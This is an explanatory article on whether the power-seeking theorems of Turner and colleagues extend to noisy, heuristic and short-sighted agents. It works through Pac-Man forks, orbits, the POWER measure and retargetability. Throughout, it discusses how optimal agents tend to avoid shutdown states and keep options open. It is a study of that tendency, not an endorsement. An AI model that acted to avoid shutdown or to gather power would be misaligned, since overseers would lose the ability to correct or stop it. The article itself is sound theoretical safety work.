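# Do power-seeking theorems for optimal agents extend to heuristic and short-sighted policies?

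## The question and the concepts it rests on

The power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about how goal-directed agents behave when they can either keep several possible futures within reach or give them up. Alexander Turner, then a graduate student at Oregon State University, and several co-authors proved the main ones between 2019 and 2022. They showed that in certain environments, keeping those futures within reach is best for most goals an agent might have. Power here means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money, for example, gives a person power, and physical restraint takes it away. An agent seeks power when it moves towards situations that give it more of this ability, and this need not involve taking anything from anybody.

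The earliest power-seeking theorems cover only optimal agents, those whose goals would not be better served by acting any other way. Machine-learning systems are not optimal. They choose with some randomness and fall back on habits learned in training, and some consider only the immediate results of their actions. The proofs for optimal agents do not establish whether such systems also tend to seek power.

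The idea behind the theorems predates the mathematics. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) called it the instrumental convergence thesis. According to this thesis, some intermediate aims make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His first example is self-preservation. An agent whose goal reaches some way into the future can often do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own survival.

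Bostrom allows for imperfect agents. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. This skill comes in degrees, and he expects agents with more of it to be more likely to notice their instrumental reasons. His argument about survival requires the agent to have a goal that extends into the future.

Some researchers, including the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, found the thesis unconvincing and suspected that it projects human drives onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to settle the question by proof in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, published in 2021 at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS). They left drives out and asked which actions are best for each goal in a precisely specified environment.

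### An agent at a fork

A small example comes from Pac-Man, the arcade game in which a player runs through a maze and avoids ghosts. The player stands at a fork. One step left leads to a ghost and ends the game. One step right leads to an empty junction, and a second step leads to either a cherry or an apple. Reaching either fruit also ends the game. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses the same fork without the junction, which this example adds to make the timing of rewards visible.

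A Markov decision process, or MDP, describes such a situation with a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of landing in each state next, given the present state and action. Here the states are the fork, the junction, game over, the cherry and the apple, and the actions are stepping left and stepping right. The probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. On this fork they are all 0 or 1, but an MDP could also describe a slippery floor where a step to the right ends in the ghost's path one time in ten. A finite MDP has finitely many states and actions. In an MDP, the agent always knows which state it is in, which is seldom true outside games.

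Game over, the cherry and the apple are terminal states, which the agent cannot leave. Modellers often use a terminal state to represent a machine being shut down. All three endings are equally final, and the two branches of the fork differ only in how many endings the agent can still reach after the first step, one on the left and two on the right.

A policy specifies what the agent does in every state, including states it will never visit. The fork example therefore has four policies, because the agent can go left or right at the fork and choose cherry or apple at the junction. The two policies that go left differ only in what the agent would do at the junction, which it never reaches.

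We compare policies using a reward function, which assigns a number to each state and represents the agent's goal. It is distinct from the game's official score and from the signal engineers use to train a system, which may or may not become the system's goal. Suppose the fork and the junction are worth 0, game over 3, the cherry 10 and the apple 5, and the agent collects a state's number at every step it spends there.

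Since the rewards arrive at different times, the comparison also needs a discount rate, written γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later reward counts. A policy that passes through states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ earns

$$R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \dots$$

Going left earns 3 from the first step on, which sums to $3\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Going right and then to the cherry earns nothing on the first step and 10 from the second on, which sums to $10\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)$. With γ at 0.5 the totals are 3 and 5 (the apple would give 2.5), so the agent does best to go right and take the cherry. With γ at 0.1 they are about 0.33 and 0.11, and left is better. The two branches tie at γ = 0.3. The term "discount rate" can mislead, because a high rate in this literature means a patient agent, since γ is the share of value that remains after each step of delay.

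An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats in total discounted reward for a given reward function, so which policy is optimal depends on the reward function. If the rewards for game over and the cherry are swapped, the optimal policy walks into the ghost at every discount rate above 0. Turner made the same point on the podcast AXRP in 2021, saying that anyone can write down a goal that rewards only dying, and for that goal dying at once is optimal. The claim about optimal agents therefore concerns how many of the possible reward functions favour each branch, and it allows that some optimal agents don't keep their options open. The question about non-optimal agents must likewise be whether an agent that chooses in some less perfect way still goes right for most of the goals it might have.

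### Four ways to fall short

An agent can be called non-optimal because of at least four different properties, and these have different effects at the fork.

An agent may choose noisily, or settle for what is good enough. The standard model of noisy choice, the Boltzmann model, gives each option a probability proportional to $e^{u/T}$, where $u$ is the option's value and $T$, the temperature, sets the amount of noise. If the three endings have values 3, 10 and 5 and the temperature is 5, the agent ends on the cherry about 62 per cent of the time, on the apple 23 per cent and at game over 15 per cent. At low temperatures it nearly always takes the cherry, and as the temperature rises the probability of each ending approaches one third. An agent that settles for good enough, called a satisficer, accepts any option above some threshold. With a threshold of 4 it accepts either fruit, and with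 a threshold of 2 it accepts any of the three endings, including game over. Both types of agent still take account of the goal and where each choice leads, but less exactly than an optimal agent does.

An agent may instead follow a heuristic policy, which applies learned or fixed rules of thumb and does not search for the best outcome. "Always step left" and "step away from any ghost next to you" are both heuristic policies, and neither takes the reward function into account. The first walks into the ghost even if the cherry is worth a million, and the second avoids the ghost even if only dying is rewarded. In the AXRP interview, Turner compared such agents to a thermostat, which responds to its surroundings without considering the possible futures of the room.

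A heuristic policy can still be optimal. The rule "avoid ghosts and prefer cherries" produces exactly the optimal policy for the numbers above at γ = 0.5. Even a lookup table can be optimal, because optimality depends on how a policy scores on a given reward function, while being heuristic depends on how the policy arrives at its choices. If the goal changes, a heuristic rule keeps making the same choices, which may no longer be optimal.

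An agent that cares only about near-term reward is called myopic. The agent with γ at 0.1 is an example. At the extreme, with γ at 0, only the next state matters, and game over gives a reward of 3 while the junction gives 0. A myopic agent need not make any mistakes. It goes left because left is the optimal policy at its own discount rate, and it falls short only by the standard of a more patient agent with the same reward function. Turner and colleagues let γ take any value from 0 to 1, so some short-sighted agents count as optimal in their sense. Short-sighted agents still differ from the agent that worries people, because the reason Bostrom gives for self-preservation depends on having a goal that extends into the future.

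The remaining property, acting one step at a time, is strictly speaking not a departure from optimality. Every policy in an MDP, including the optimal one, receives the present state and returns one action, then does the same for the next state. At the fork with γ at 0.5, the optimal policy returns a single step to the right, into a junction that gives no reward itself. That step is optimal because of the rewards the junction leads to, which were counted when the policy was scored.

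The Q-value of an action in a state measures how well the agent can achieve its goal if it takes that action there and acts as well as possible afterwards. In the example, it is 3 for left and 5 for right. An agent with a correct table of Q-values never has to plan, because it can take the action with the highest Q-value in each state. Its choices still account for later rewards to the extent that the Q-values do. Conversely, an agent could write out a ten-step plan and still be myopic if it ranked plans by the reward from the first step.

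Acting one step at a time does not make an agent short-sighted. Language models produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and software agents decide on one action, look at the result and decide on the next, but neither output format shows what the system's horizon is. Finding that out requires knowing what the training rewarded and what the system takes into account when it picks each step.

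These properties can also occur together. A myopic agent can be noisy, and a fixed rule can encode a great deal of foresight from its designers or a long training run.

The optimal agent is not necessarily the worst case for power-seeking, because at least one classic motive for gathering resources exists only when an agent is limited. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised an example with Turner in which the goal is to compute as many digits of pi as possible. An agent with limited powers of thought has an obvious reason to acquire more computers. The optimal policy has no such reason, since it simply writes down the correct digits, so a theory of optimal policies leaves this motive out. Turner agreed that his formalism cannot represent an agent that reasons about its own thinking, and attributed part of the difficulty to this.

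### What the first proofs covered

Turner and colleagues proved their result only for optimal policies in finite MDPs. They acknowledged that in most real tasks the agent cannot observe the full state, and that in large environments even learned policies that outperform people are rarely optimal. They left suboptimal policies to future work, but wrote that "we expect the key conclusions to generalize". Their reason was that reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward, aims to move learned policies towards optimality.

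That reason is weak on its own, because a policy can come very close to the optimum and still take the other branch. If the cherry is worth 10, game over is worth 9.9, and the agent is patient enough that one step of delay hardly matters, a policy that walks into the ghost collects about 99 per cent of the best possible total. If game over is worth 0, any policy that scores well has to avoid the ghost. Closeness to the optimum constrains behaviour only where the branches differ in value by more than the policy's shortfall from the optimum, and how often they do depends on the goals in question.

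An optimal policy is also defined by the true consequences of every action, whether or not any agent could have learned them. Turner and colleagues give the example of a lottery, where some policy picks the winning ticket, yet it would be strange to say that the buyer has the power to win. In a large environment nobody can compute the optimal policy, and a learner may never try the one action in billions that leads to an interesting outcome.

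Turner was more guarded in the interview than in the paper. He called optimal policies "pretty unrealistic" in real-world settings and said that the paper by itself should not much change anyone's estimate of the risk from real AI systems. A year later, Turner and Tadepalli started from the premise that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal. They replaced optimality with a property they call retargetability, which is roughly how easily a change of goal redirects the agent's choice.

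The answer has practical consequences. Turner and colleagues used their theorems to warn that designers may not be able to rely on switching off a far-sighted optimal agent that misbehaves, because such agents would generally prevent it if they could. If the argument needs optimality, the warning applies only to machines that nobody can build, and the theorems have little bearing on any system that exists. If a weaker condition is enough, the warning's reach depends on what that condition is. A noisy chooser at the fork may still favour the fruit for most goals, while the rule "always step left" favours it for none, so a result for one kind of imperfect agent cannot be assumed to hold for others.

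## Why most goals favour open options for an optimal agent

For an optimal agent, the argument is based on counting goals. Suppose a warehouse robot can end up in one of three lasting conditions: stopped, running and sorting parcels, or running and sweeping floors. Its goal assigns the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes in one of six possible orders, and the robot brings about the outcome with the highest value.

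| Stopped | Sorting | Sweeping | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Stopped |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Stopped |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Sorting |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Sorting |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Sweeping |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Sweeping |

In four of the six reshufflings, the robot does best to keep running. Two of the three outcomes have it running and one has it stopped, so the top value, 10, lands on a running outcome twice as often as on the stopped one. Any three different values give the same result, because an optimal agent uses only their ranking (some other decision rules also respond to the size of the gaps). With $n$ running outcomes and one stopped outcome, running is best in $n/(n+1)$ of the reshufflings.

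A pairing argument gives the same conclusion and carries over to harder cases. Swapping the values of "stopped" and "sorting" in every row turns the first row into the third and the second into the fourth. Each goal for which stopping is best therefore has a partner for which sorting is best, and no two goals share a partner, so sorting is best for at least as many goals as stopping. The two rows where sweeping is best are outside these pairs and also favour running, so running is best for more goals than stopping.

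Turner and colleagues define a goal's orbit as the set of all versions of it that reshuffling produces. In their sense of "most", one option set is better than another for most goals if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favour the first as strictly favour the second. Indifferent members don't count. For example, with the values 10, 10 and 0, the orbit has three members. Stopping ties for best in two of them and loses in the third, so one member strictly favours running and none strictly favours stopping. If all three values are equal, the orbit has a single, indifferent member.

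This definition is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most" because it allows an exact tie, but stronger because a single unfavourable orbit makes the claim false. It also counts every member of an orbit equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that designers may be more likely to specify some members than others, so the count alone doesn't show what to expect of any real system.

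### Options as paths through time

In a Markov decision process an agent collects reward at every step, so each option has to describe a whole path. Turner and colleagues do this with visit distributions. A visit distribution lists, for every state, how many times a policy visits it, with later visits discounted:

$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}\right]$$

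Here $\mathbf{e}_{s_t}$ is a list with a 1 for the state the agent occupies at time $t$ and a 0 for every other state. Multiplying each state's discounted visits by its reward and adding the results gives the policy's total discounted reward.

At the Pac-Man fork with γ at 0.5, going left gives one discounted visit to the fork and one to game over. Going right for the cherry gives one visit to the fork, half a visit to the junction and half a visit to the cherry. Discounted visits always add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, here 2, so policies differ only in how they spread this total over the states. An action leaves more options open when more visit distributions are available after it.

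The pairing argument requires matching paths that follow one action with paths that follow another. Suppose we can swap some states in pairs, leaving the rest unchanged, so that every visit distribution available after the first action turns into one available after the second. Turner and colleagues then say that the second action's set of visit distributions contains a copy of the first's.

The fork does not meet this condition. The left path reaches game over after one step and stays there, while both right-hand paths pass through the junction first, so no swap turns the left path into a right-hand one. Adding an empty corridor square between the fork and the ghost fixes this, because dying then also takes two steps. Swapping the corridor with the junction, and game over with the cherry, now turns the left path into the cherry path at every discount rate, and the apple path has no counterpart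 on the left.

The proof is the same as for the robot. If going left is strictly best under a reward function, swapping the rewards of the paired states makes going right strictly best, because the cherry path then earns what the left path earned before, and the left path earns the smaller amount that the cherry path earned. Every reward function that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right.

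Proposition 6.9 in the paper is the general version. If the visit distributions after one action contain a copy of those after another, the action with more options tends to be optimal and to lead to states with more POWER (the paper's formal measure, defined below). This holds at every discount rate from 0 to 1, given some conditions on whether the agent can return. At γ = 0, the agent at the repaired fork compares only the corridor and the junction, and neither is favoured.

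Turner and colleagues apply the proposition to a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. If the robot breaks the vase at once, only futures with a broken vase remain. If it leaves the vase alone, it has a matching set of futures with an intact vase, plus those in which it breaks the vase later. So optimal policies tend not to break the vase immediately. Critics objected that many goals have nothing to do with vases, and that every goal for which an intact vase is better has a mirror image for which a broken one is better. Both points are correct and compatible with the proposition. The definition of "most" leaves out indifferent goals, and the proposition concerns only breaking the vase now, so the robot may well break it eventually. The majority comes from goals for which it is best to have an intact vase first and a broken one later.

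The copy condition is demanding, and the original fork, without the corridor, shows what can happen when it fails. Suppose the five states have rewards of 0, 8, 12, 14 and 15 in some order, giving 120 reshufflings. At γ = 0.5, going left is best in 70 of them and going right in 50. The left branch quickly settles on one state's reward, while the right branch gives half of its remaining weight to the junction, which the agent must pass through and cannot stay in. Going left is always best when the junction's reward is 0. At γ = 0.95 the junction matters much less, and going right is best in 80 reshufflings and going left in 40.

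Averaging over random goals hides this failure. If each state's reward is an independent random draw, uniform between 0 and 1, then going right is best with probability $1/2 + \gamma/6$, which is above one half at every discount rate except 0. Someone with that prior over goals should bet on the agent going right even at γ = 0.5. The claim about "most" goals is still false at γ = 0.5, because it has to hold in every orbit and fails in one.

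### The long run and shutdown

As γ approaches 1, an optimal agent maximises its average reward per step, and a brief passage through a junction has no effect on that average. Turner and colleagues therefore replace visit distributions with recurrent state distributions, which record the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state. At the original fork, going left means spending all of the long run at game over, and going right means spending it all at the cherry or all at the apple. Swapping game over with the cherry now turns the left option into a copy of one of the right options, without any corridor.

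Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of long-run distributions over states that the agent can reach from its present state. It applies when the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one, and neither set shares states with any other long-run distribution that could be uniquely best for some reward function. Under these conditions, for most reward functions, an agent that maximises average reward tends to end up in the larger set. The second condition ensures that swapping states within the two sets doesn't change the value of those other distributions.

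Corollary 6.14 applies this to states where the agent can remain forever. If the agent can settle with certainty in at least two such states, then for any one of them, most reward functions make it optimal to end up elsewhere. With a third such state, the tendency is strict. The agent may still pass through a state where it would not settle. For example, a robot may pause in the centre of a room on its way to somewhere better, even if staying there is best for few goals.

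A shutdown state is different because the agent cannot leave it, so an agent that ends up anywhere else must never have entered it. If a terminal state represents shutdown and the agent can settle in other states, average-optimal policies therefore tend to avoid shutdown altogether. Turner and colleagues make this argument for Pac-Man, where one step to the left is fatal and other directions lead to thousands of possible long-run distributions. They consider all reward functions over the game's states, few of which resemble its official score.

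The corollary guarantees only that, in each orbit, at least as many goals favour avoiding shutdown as favour accepting it. The margin is often much larger. If the agent can also settle in any of 1,000 other states, and all rewards differ, shutdown is best in at most one reshuffling in 1,001. Turner and colleagues did not prove a general bound of this kind and left open whether having many possible swaps guarantees a stronger tendency. Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports later lower bounds, under which the share of goals that lead to power-seeking grows with the power at stake.

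These long-run results hold for average reward. For any reward function with one strictly best long-run branch, an agent with a discount rate close enough to 1 makes the same choice, but how close depends on the rewards. Turner and colleagues conjecture in their discussion, but do not prove, that optimal policies at high discount rates tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. None of their theorems involves other agents.

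### Measuring power

Nothing in the pairing argument needs a definition of power. Turner and colleagues add one so that they can check whether the actions that tend to be optimal also leave the agent better able to achieve goals in general. Their measure, POWER, averages the best result the agent could get from a state over a distribution $D$ of reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}_D(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

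$V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the optimal value of state $s$, the total discounted reward an optimal policy earns from there under the reward function $R$. The formula subtracts the state's own reward because the agent is already there and cannot change it. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

With independent uniform rewards between 0 and 1, game over has a POWER of 1/2, since the agent stays there and its reward is a single random draw. The junction has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. Neither value depends on the discount rate. An action seeks more POWER than another if the states it leads to have more POWER on average, so going right is the power-seeking action here.

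The ranking of states by POWER depends on the distribution $D$ over reward functions. If $D$ contains only a reward function that rewards only game over, game over has the most POWER of any state. The results on POWER therefore also hold for "most" distributions, where "most" is counted within an orbit, the set of distributions produced by reshuffling which state gets which rewards.

The definition of POWER does not by itself imply that optimal agents head for high-POWER states. Turner corrected his early account of the result after Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy pointed out the problem. The correction, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, uses an example that Shah suggested. A student can go to college, which leads to two possible careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third. A trade-school graduate can still go to college afterwards.

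Suppose only careers carry reward, each career's reward is a uniform draw, and the student is very patient. Trade school keeps all three careers open, so its POWER is 3/4, the average of the largest of three draws. College has a POWER of 2/3. But for two-thirds of the possible goals, the best career is one of the two college careers, and a student with one of those goals gains nothing by going to trade school first. Trade school is therefore optimal for only one-third of goals. Turner and colleagues give an abstract environment with the same four numbers in an appendix.

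POWER and optimality give different results here because POWER averages value over goals, while optimality counts the goals for which a choice is best. A student who should have gone straight to college loses very little by the detour through trade school, so the detour barely lowers the average, but trade school is still the wrong choice for that student. Turner concluded that the example rules out a general theorem that agents seek the states with the most power, because the best place to go depends on where the agent starts.

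The example does not contradict the 2021 theorems, since their conditions exclude it. Theorem 6.13 applies to a choice between two actions only if the long-run options they leave open are disjoint. Here, trade school leaves open every long-run option that college does.

### Cycles, reversible actions and chance

Critics of the paper have argued that conditions like this one exclude most interesting environments. They say the theorems do not cover states from which the agent can take a reversible action, may fail in environments with cycles, and almost never apply in stochastic environments.

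The claim about cycles is too strong, because the paper's main worked example has loops on both sides of its fork and Proposition 6.9 applies to it. Loops still make a match harder to find. If the agent can alternate between two states on the smaller side, the larger side must also have two states the agent can alternate between with the same timing. The copy condition fails if only the smaller side has a loop of a particular length.

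Reversible actions are a more serious problem because they can violate the conditions of Proposition 6.9. Its claim about POWER requires that the agent cannot return to the fork after taking the smaller option, though it may return after taking the larger one. Its claim about optimality requires that the agent can reach the states beyond the fork only by taking one of the two actions being compared, or an equivalent one. This second condition fails if the agent can return to a fork that has a third exit. In the long-run results, a path back makes the options behind the two actions overlap, as they do for trade school and college.

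A one-way street with five parking places illustrates the effect of overlap. At each of the first four places, the driver can stay for good or move on to the next, and at the fifth the driver must stay. With uniformly distributed rewards and a very patient driver, the POWER of the five places, in order, is 5/6, 4/5, 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2. Staying at the first place preserves the most POWER, but it is optimal only when that place has the highest reward, which is true for one goal in five. For the other four in five, the optimal choice is to move on and lose POWER.

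Corollary 6.14 still holds for this street, because the scrapyard is the best final place for only one goal in five. Turner and colleagues warn that the theorem concerns where agents tend to end up, not which actions they tend to take to get there. To draw conclusions about a single action, they look for a fork whose branches share no long-run options. They think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible. Whenever shutdown is one step away, the agent faces such a fork, because it can do nothing else after shutting down.

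It also makes sense for the theory to leave out reversible steps when the agent is patient, because these steps change POWER little. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$, which is 0.01 at γ = 0.99. The restriction matters more for the conjecture about resources, because gathering resources usually takes many steps and an agent can undo some of them.

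The critics have a strong case about randomness. The definitions allow random transitions, and Turner and colleagues describe their theorems as applying to stochastic environments, but a copy must reproduce every probability exactly. If one ghost in Pac-Man moves at random, no policy can guarantee a particular final state, except perhaps by walking into a ghost at once, because the ghost's position is part of the state. Corollary 6.14 requires at least two states in which the agent can settle with certainty, so it does not apply. The paper's claim about Pac-Man therefore depends on ghosts that move predictably. Turner and colleagues concede in their discussion that irregular randomness can make the similarity condition hard to meet, and they leave "almost similar" cases to future work.

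An environment that almost has the right symmetry can still show almost the same overall tendency. Suppose that going right in the fork lets a patient player choose a fruit, but with a 1 per cent chance of getting the other one. No swap now produces a copy, but with uniform rewards, going right is still best for 66.3 per cent of goals, compared with 66.7 per cent before.

Now suppose the three endings are worth 10, 9.99 and 0. When game over is worth 9.99, the player can expect at most 9.9 from going right, so left is better. Game over is the better choice in four of the six reshufflings, so the claim about "most" goals is false here. With a small amount of randomness, the guarantee no longer holds for every orbit, though the tendency remains for goals whose values are reasonably spread out. That tendency is probably enough to support the informal claim that survival serves most goals, but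 it depends on an assumption about how the values are spread, which the exact theorem doesn't need.

Turner describes his conditions in the dissertation as "reasonably broad", which is fair for deterministic environments where shutdown competes with many other lasting outcomes. The exact theorems alone establish very little about environments with irregular randomness, which include most of the real world.

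### Where the proofs use optimality

These results rely on optimality partly through the choice rule. In the pairing argument, the cherry path earns more than the left path after a swap, so the agent goes right. That last step requires an agent that always takes the better path, which noisy agents and agents with fixed habits may not do. The visit distributions, the copies and the orbits depend only on the environment and the possible goals, so they stay the same whatever the agent does. Extending the argument to non-optimal agents therefore requires a weaker condition on how the agent chooses, such as Turner and Tadepalli's retargetability.

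The definition of POWER also assumes optimality, since it uses the optimal value $V^*_R$. An appendix to the 2021 paper replaces the optimal policy with whatever policy the agent would follow for each reward function, and gives an example in which the two measures give different results.

In this example the agent has $10^{10^{10}}$ actions. Half of them lead to a room on the left and half to a room on the right. In the left room, half the actions lead to one ending and half to another. The right room has three endings. One action leads to the first, one to the second, and all the others to the third. An agent learning by trial and error will soon find both endings on the left and the common ending on the right, but it has practically no chance of finding the two rare actions.

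With uniform rewards and a patient agent, an optimal policy can choose among all five endings, so the starting point has a POWER of 5/6. The learner can choose among only three, which gives 3/4, and an agent acting at random gets 1/2. The right room is worth 3/4 to the optimal agent and the left room 2/3. The left room is still worth 2/3 to the learner, but the right room is worth only 1/2, so the ranking of the two rooms reverses.

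An optimal agent that seeks POWER would therefore go right, while a learner that wants to keep open the options it can actually use would go left. Proving that imperfect agents tend to keep their options open would not by itself show that they move towards states with higher POWER, as defined in 2021.

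## Retargetability, the condition that replaces optimality

The pairing argument works because swapping the values of two outcomes changes the warehouse robot's choice. Each goal is a list of the values of stopping, sorting and sweeping, in that order. The optimal robot stops when the goal is (10, 5, 0). Swapping the first two values gives (5, 10, 0), and the optimal robot then sorts.

A robot need not be optimal to change its choice in this way. A robot that always brings about the second-best outcome stops with (5, 10, 0) and sorts after the same swap, with (10, 5, 0). Across the six reshufflings, it stops in two and keeps running in four, the same split as for the optimal robot.

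Turner and Tadepalli turned this observation into a condition on decision procedures and called it retargetability. Roughly, whenever a retargetable procedure favours the smaller set of options, some reshuffling of its input makes it favour the larger set. The conclusion about most goals holds for any procedure with this property, optimal or not.

### A single reshuffling

The definition compares two sets of outcomes, $A$ and $B$. For the robot, $A$ contains only stopping, and $B$ contains sorting and sweeping. The procedure takes an input θ (theta), called its targeting parameter, from a set Θ of possible inputs. The robot's θ is its list of three values. For now, $f(A\mid\theta)$ is the probability that the procedure selects an outcome in $A$ when its input is θ, though in general $f$ can be any numerical score. A reshuffling φ (phi) rearranges the entries of θ to give $\phi\cdot\theta$.

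Under Definition 3.3, $f$ is simply retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if there is a reshuffling φ such that, for every θ in Θ,

$$f(A\mid\theta) > f(B\mid\theta) \;\Rightarrow\; f(A\mid\phi\cdot\theta) < f(B\mid\phi\cdot\theta).$$

The same φ has to work for every input that favours $A$, as the swap of stopping and sorting does for the optimal robot.

The definition places no condition on inputs that already favour $B$. For example, the robot sweeps with (0, 5, 10) and still sweeps after the swap, with (5, 0, 10). No reshuffling could retarget the robot in the opposite direction, because it would have to turn the four goals that favour running into four different goals that favour stopping, and only two goals favour stopping.

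Turner and Tadepalli show in Proposition 3.4 that a simply retargetable procedure favours $B$ over $A$ for most inputs. One reshuffling is therefore enough to guarantee that, in every orbit, at least as many inputs favour $B$ as favour $A$.

### Several reshufflings at once

Turner and colleagues had asked in 2021 whether a larger number of suitable swaps would guarantee a stronger tendency. Turner and Tadepalli answered yes, using a second definition. Under Definition 3.5, $f$ is retargetable $n$ times over from $A$ to $B$ if, for each orbit, we can choose $n$ reshufflings $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n$ that meet three conditions for every member θ that favours $A$:

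1. Every reshuffling flips the choice: $f(A\mid\phi_i\cdot\theta) < f(B\mid\phi_i\cdot\theta)$ for each $i$.
2. Every result is an admissible input: $\phi_i\cdot\theta$ belongs to Θ.
3. Different reshufflings give distinct results: if $i \neq j$, then $\phi_i\cdot\theta \neq \phi_j\cdot\theta'$ for every θ′ in the orbit that favours $A$.

The optimal robot meets these conditions with $n = 2$. One reshuffling swaps the values of stopping and sorting, and the other swaps those of stopping and sweeping. They turn (10, 5, 0) into (5, 10, 0) and (0, 5, 10), and they turn (10, 0, 5) into (0, 10, 5) and (5, 0, 10). All four results are different, and the robot keeps running under each of them.

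Admissibility matters when Θ excludes some goals. If the engineers always give stopping the highest value, Θ contains only goals such as (10, 5, 0) and (10, 0, 5). Both swaps then produce goals outside Θ, and the optimal robot stops for every goal it might have. "Most goals" in these theorems means most members of a set of possible goals, and that set must contain enough reshuffled versions of the goals that favour $A$. The same requirement appears in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), where θ is a list of rewards for states and the comparison is between two sets of actions in a given state.

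The distinctness condition is needed because two reshufflings can both flip every choice without guaranteeing a larger majority than one would. In a warehouse version of an example from Turner and Tadepalli's appendix, a robot stops if its goal is (10, 5, 0), (5, 0, 10) or (0, 10, 5), and keeps running if it is any of the other three orderings. Swapping the value of stopping with that of either sorting or sweeping always turns a stopping goal into a running one. But both swaps produce the same three running goals, so the orbit splits evenly.

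### The proof by counting

If $f$ is retargetable $n$ times over from $A$ to $B$, then every orbit has at least $n$ times as many members that favour $B$ as members that favour $A$ (Theorem 3.6, proved by counting alone).

If $a$ members of an orbit favour $A$, then applying $\phi_1$ to each of them gives $a$ different members that favour $B$. The results favour $B$ because $\phi_1$ flips the choice, and they belong to the orbit because they are admissible. They are all different because we can undo a reshuffling, so two different goals can't give the same result under $\phi_1$.

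Applying $\phi_2$ gives another $a$ members, and the distinctness condition ensures that we have not already counted any of them. After all $n$ reshufflings, we have found $n \times a$ different members that favour $B$, which is what the theorem requires. For the optimal robot, $a$ is 2 and $n$ is 2, and these four members are all the goals that favour running.

The proof doesn't depend on how the procedure reaches its choice, and it doesn't require a Markov decision process or assume that $B$ has more outcomes than $A$. The sizes of the two sets matter only when we look for suitable reshufflings, because if a robot's choices follow the values, a larger $B$ gives us more places to move the top value to.

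Retargetability is sufficient but not necessary for a procedure to favour the larger set. Suppose a robot stops only for the goals (10, 5, 0) and (0, 10, 5) and runs for the other four, a ratio of two to one. Only three reshufflings flip both stopping goals, and any two of them produce one result in common. The procedure is therefore not retargetable twice over, which would require two reshufflings with no results in common.

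### What the factor n guarantees

If at least $n$ members of an orbit favour $B$ for each one that favours $A$, then at least $n/(n+1)$ of the orbit favours $B$ or is indifferent. This lower bound is a half for $n = 1$, four-fifths for $n = 4$, and 99.8 per cent for $n = 500$.

Turner and Tadepalli's case with $n = 4$ comes from the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. At the start the agent has five actions: up, down, left, right and jump. $A$ contains only "down" and $B$ contains the other four. The agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward, breaking ties at random. Swapping the reward for "down" with that of each other action gives four reshufflings that meet the conditions. Five different rewards can be assigned to the actions in 120 ways. "Down" has the highest reward in 24 of these, and another action does in the remaining 96.

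The guaranteed share includes members that are indifferent between $A$ and $B$. Suppose two actions have a reward of 1 and the other three have 0. In four of the ten ways to assign these rewards, "down" ties for the highest reward, and the agent is equally likely to choose from $A$ or from $B$. In the other six it always chooses from $B$. All ten members favour $B$ or are indifferent, but only 60 per cent strictly favour $B$, which is less than four-fifths.

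The share also doesn't measure how likely a player is to choose from $B$, because it counts a slight preference the same as a certain choice. For example, suppose a player always presses "down" when it has the strictly highest reward, and otherwise presses it with probability 0.49 and some other button with probability 0.51. The theorem applies with $n = 4$, and four-fifths of the reshufflings of five different rewards favour $B$. But averaged over all the reshufflings, the player presses "down" about 59 per cent of the time.

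Results for different pairs of option sets do not combine into a ranking. Turner and colleagues noted in 2021 that the comparisons hold only pairwise, since the goals that make up one majority need not be those that make up another. The majorities can form a cycle. Suppose an orbit has three goals, and under each one an agent chooses among three option sets with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The order from most to least likely is $X$, $Y$, $Z$ under the first goal, $Y$, $Z$, $X$ under the second, and $Z$, $X$, $Y$ under the third. Two of the three goals then favour $X$ over $Y$, two favour $Y$ over $Z$, and two favour $Z$ over $X$.

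### Random, numerical and stubborn choosers

Turner and Tadepalli show what the definition includes with three simple procedures for choosing between the ghost ($A$) and the two fruits ($B$) at the Pac-Man fork.

The random chooser picks one of the three endings with equal probability, whatever its goal, and then goes there, which differs from moving at random at every step. It ends up with a fruit two-thirds of the time for every input. The conditions apply only to inputs that favour the ghost, and here there are none, so the random chooser satisfies them trivially for any $n$. Calling this agent "retargetable" is misleading, because changing its goal has no effect on its choice.

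The numerical rule takes a whole number from 1 to 6 and chooses the ghost if the number is 1 and a fruit otherwise. The number is not a goal and assigns no value to anything, but we can still swap one number for another. Swapping 1 with 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 gives five different inputs, each of which changes the choice from the ghost to a fruit. The rule is therefore retargetable in five ways, and five-sixths of its inputs lead to a fruit.

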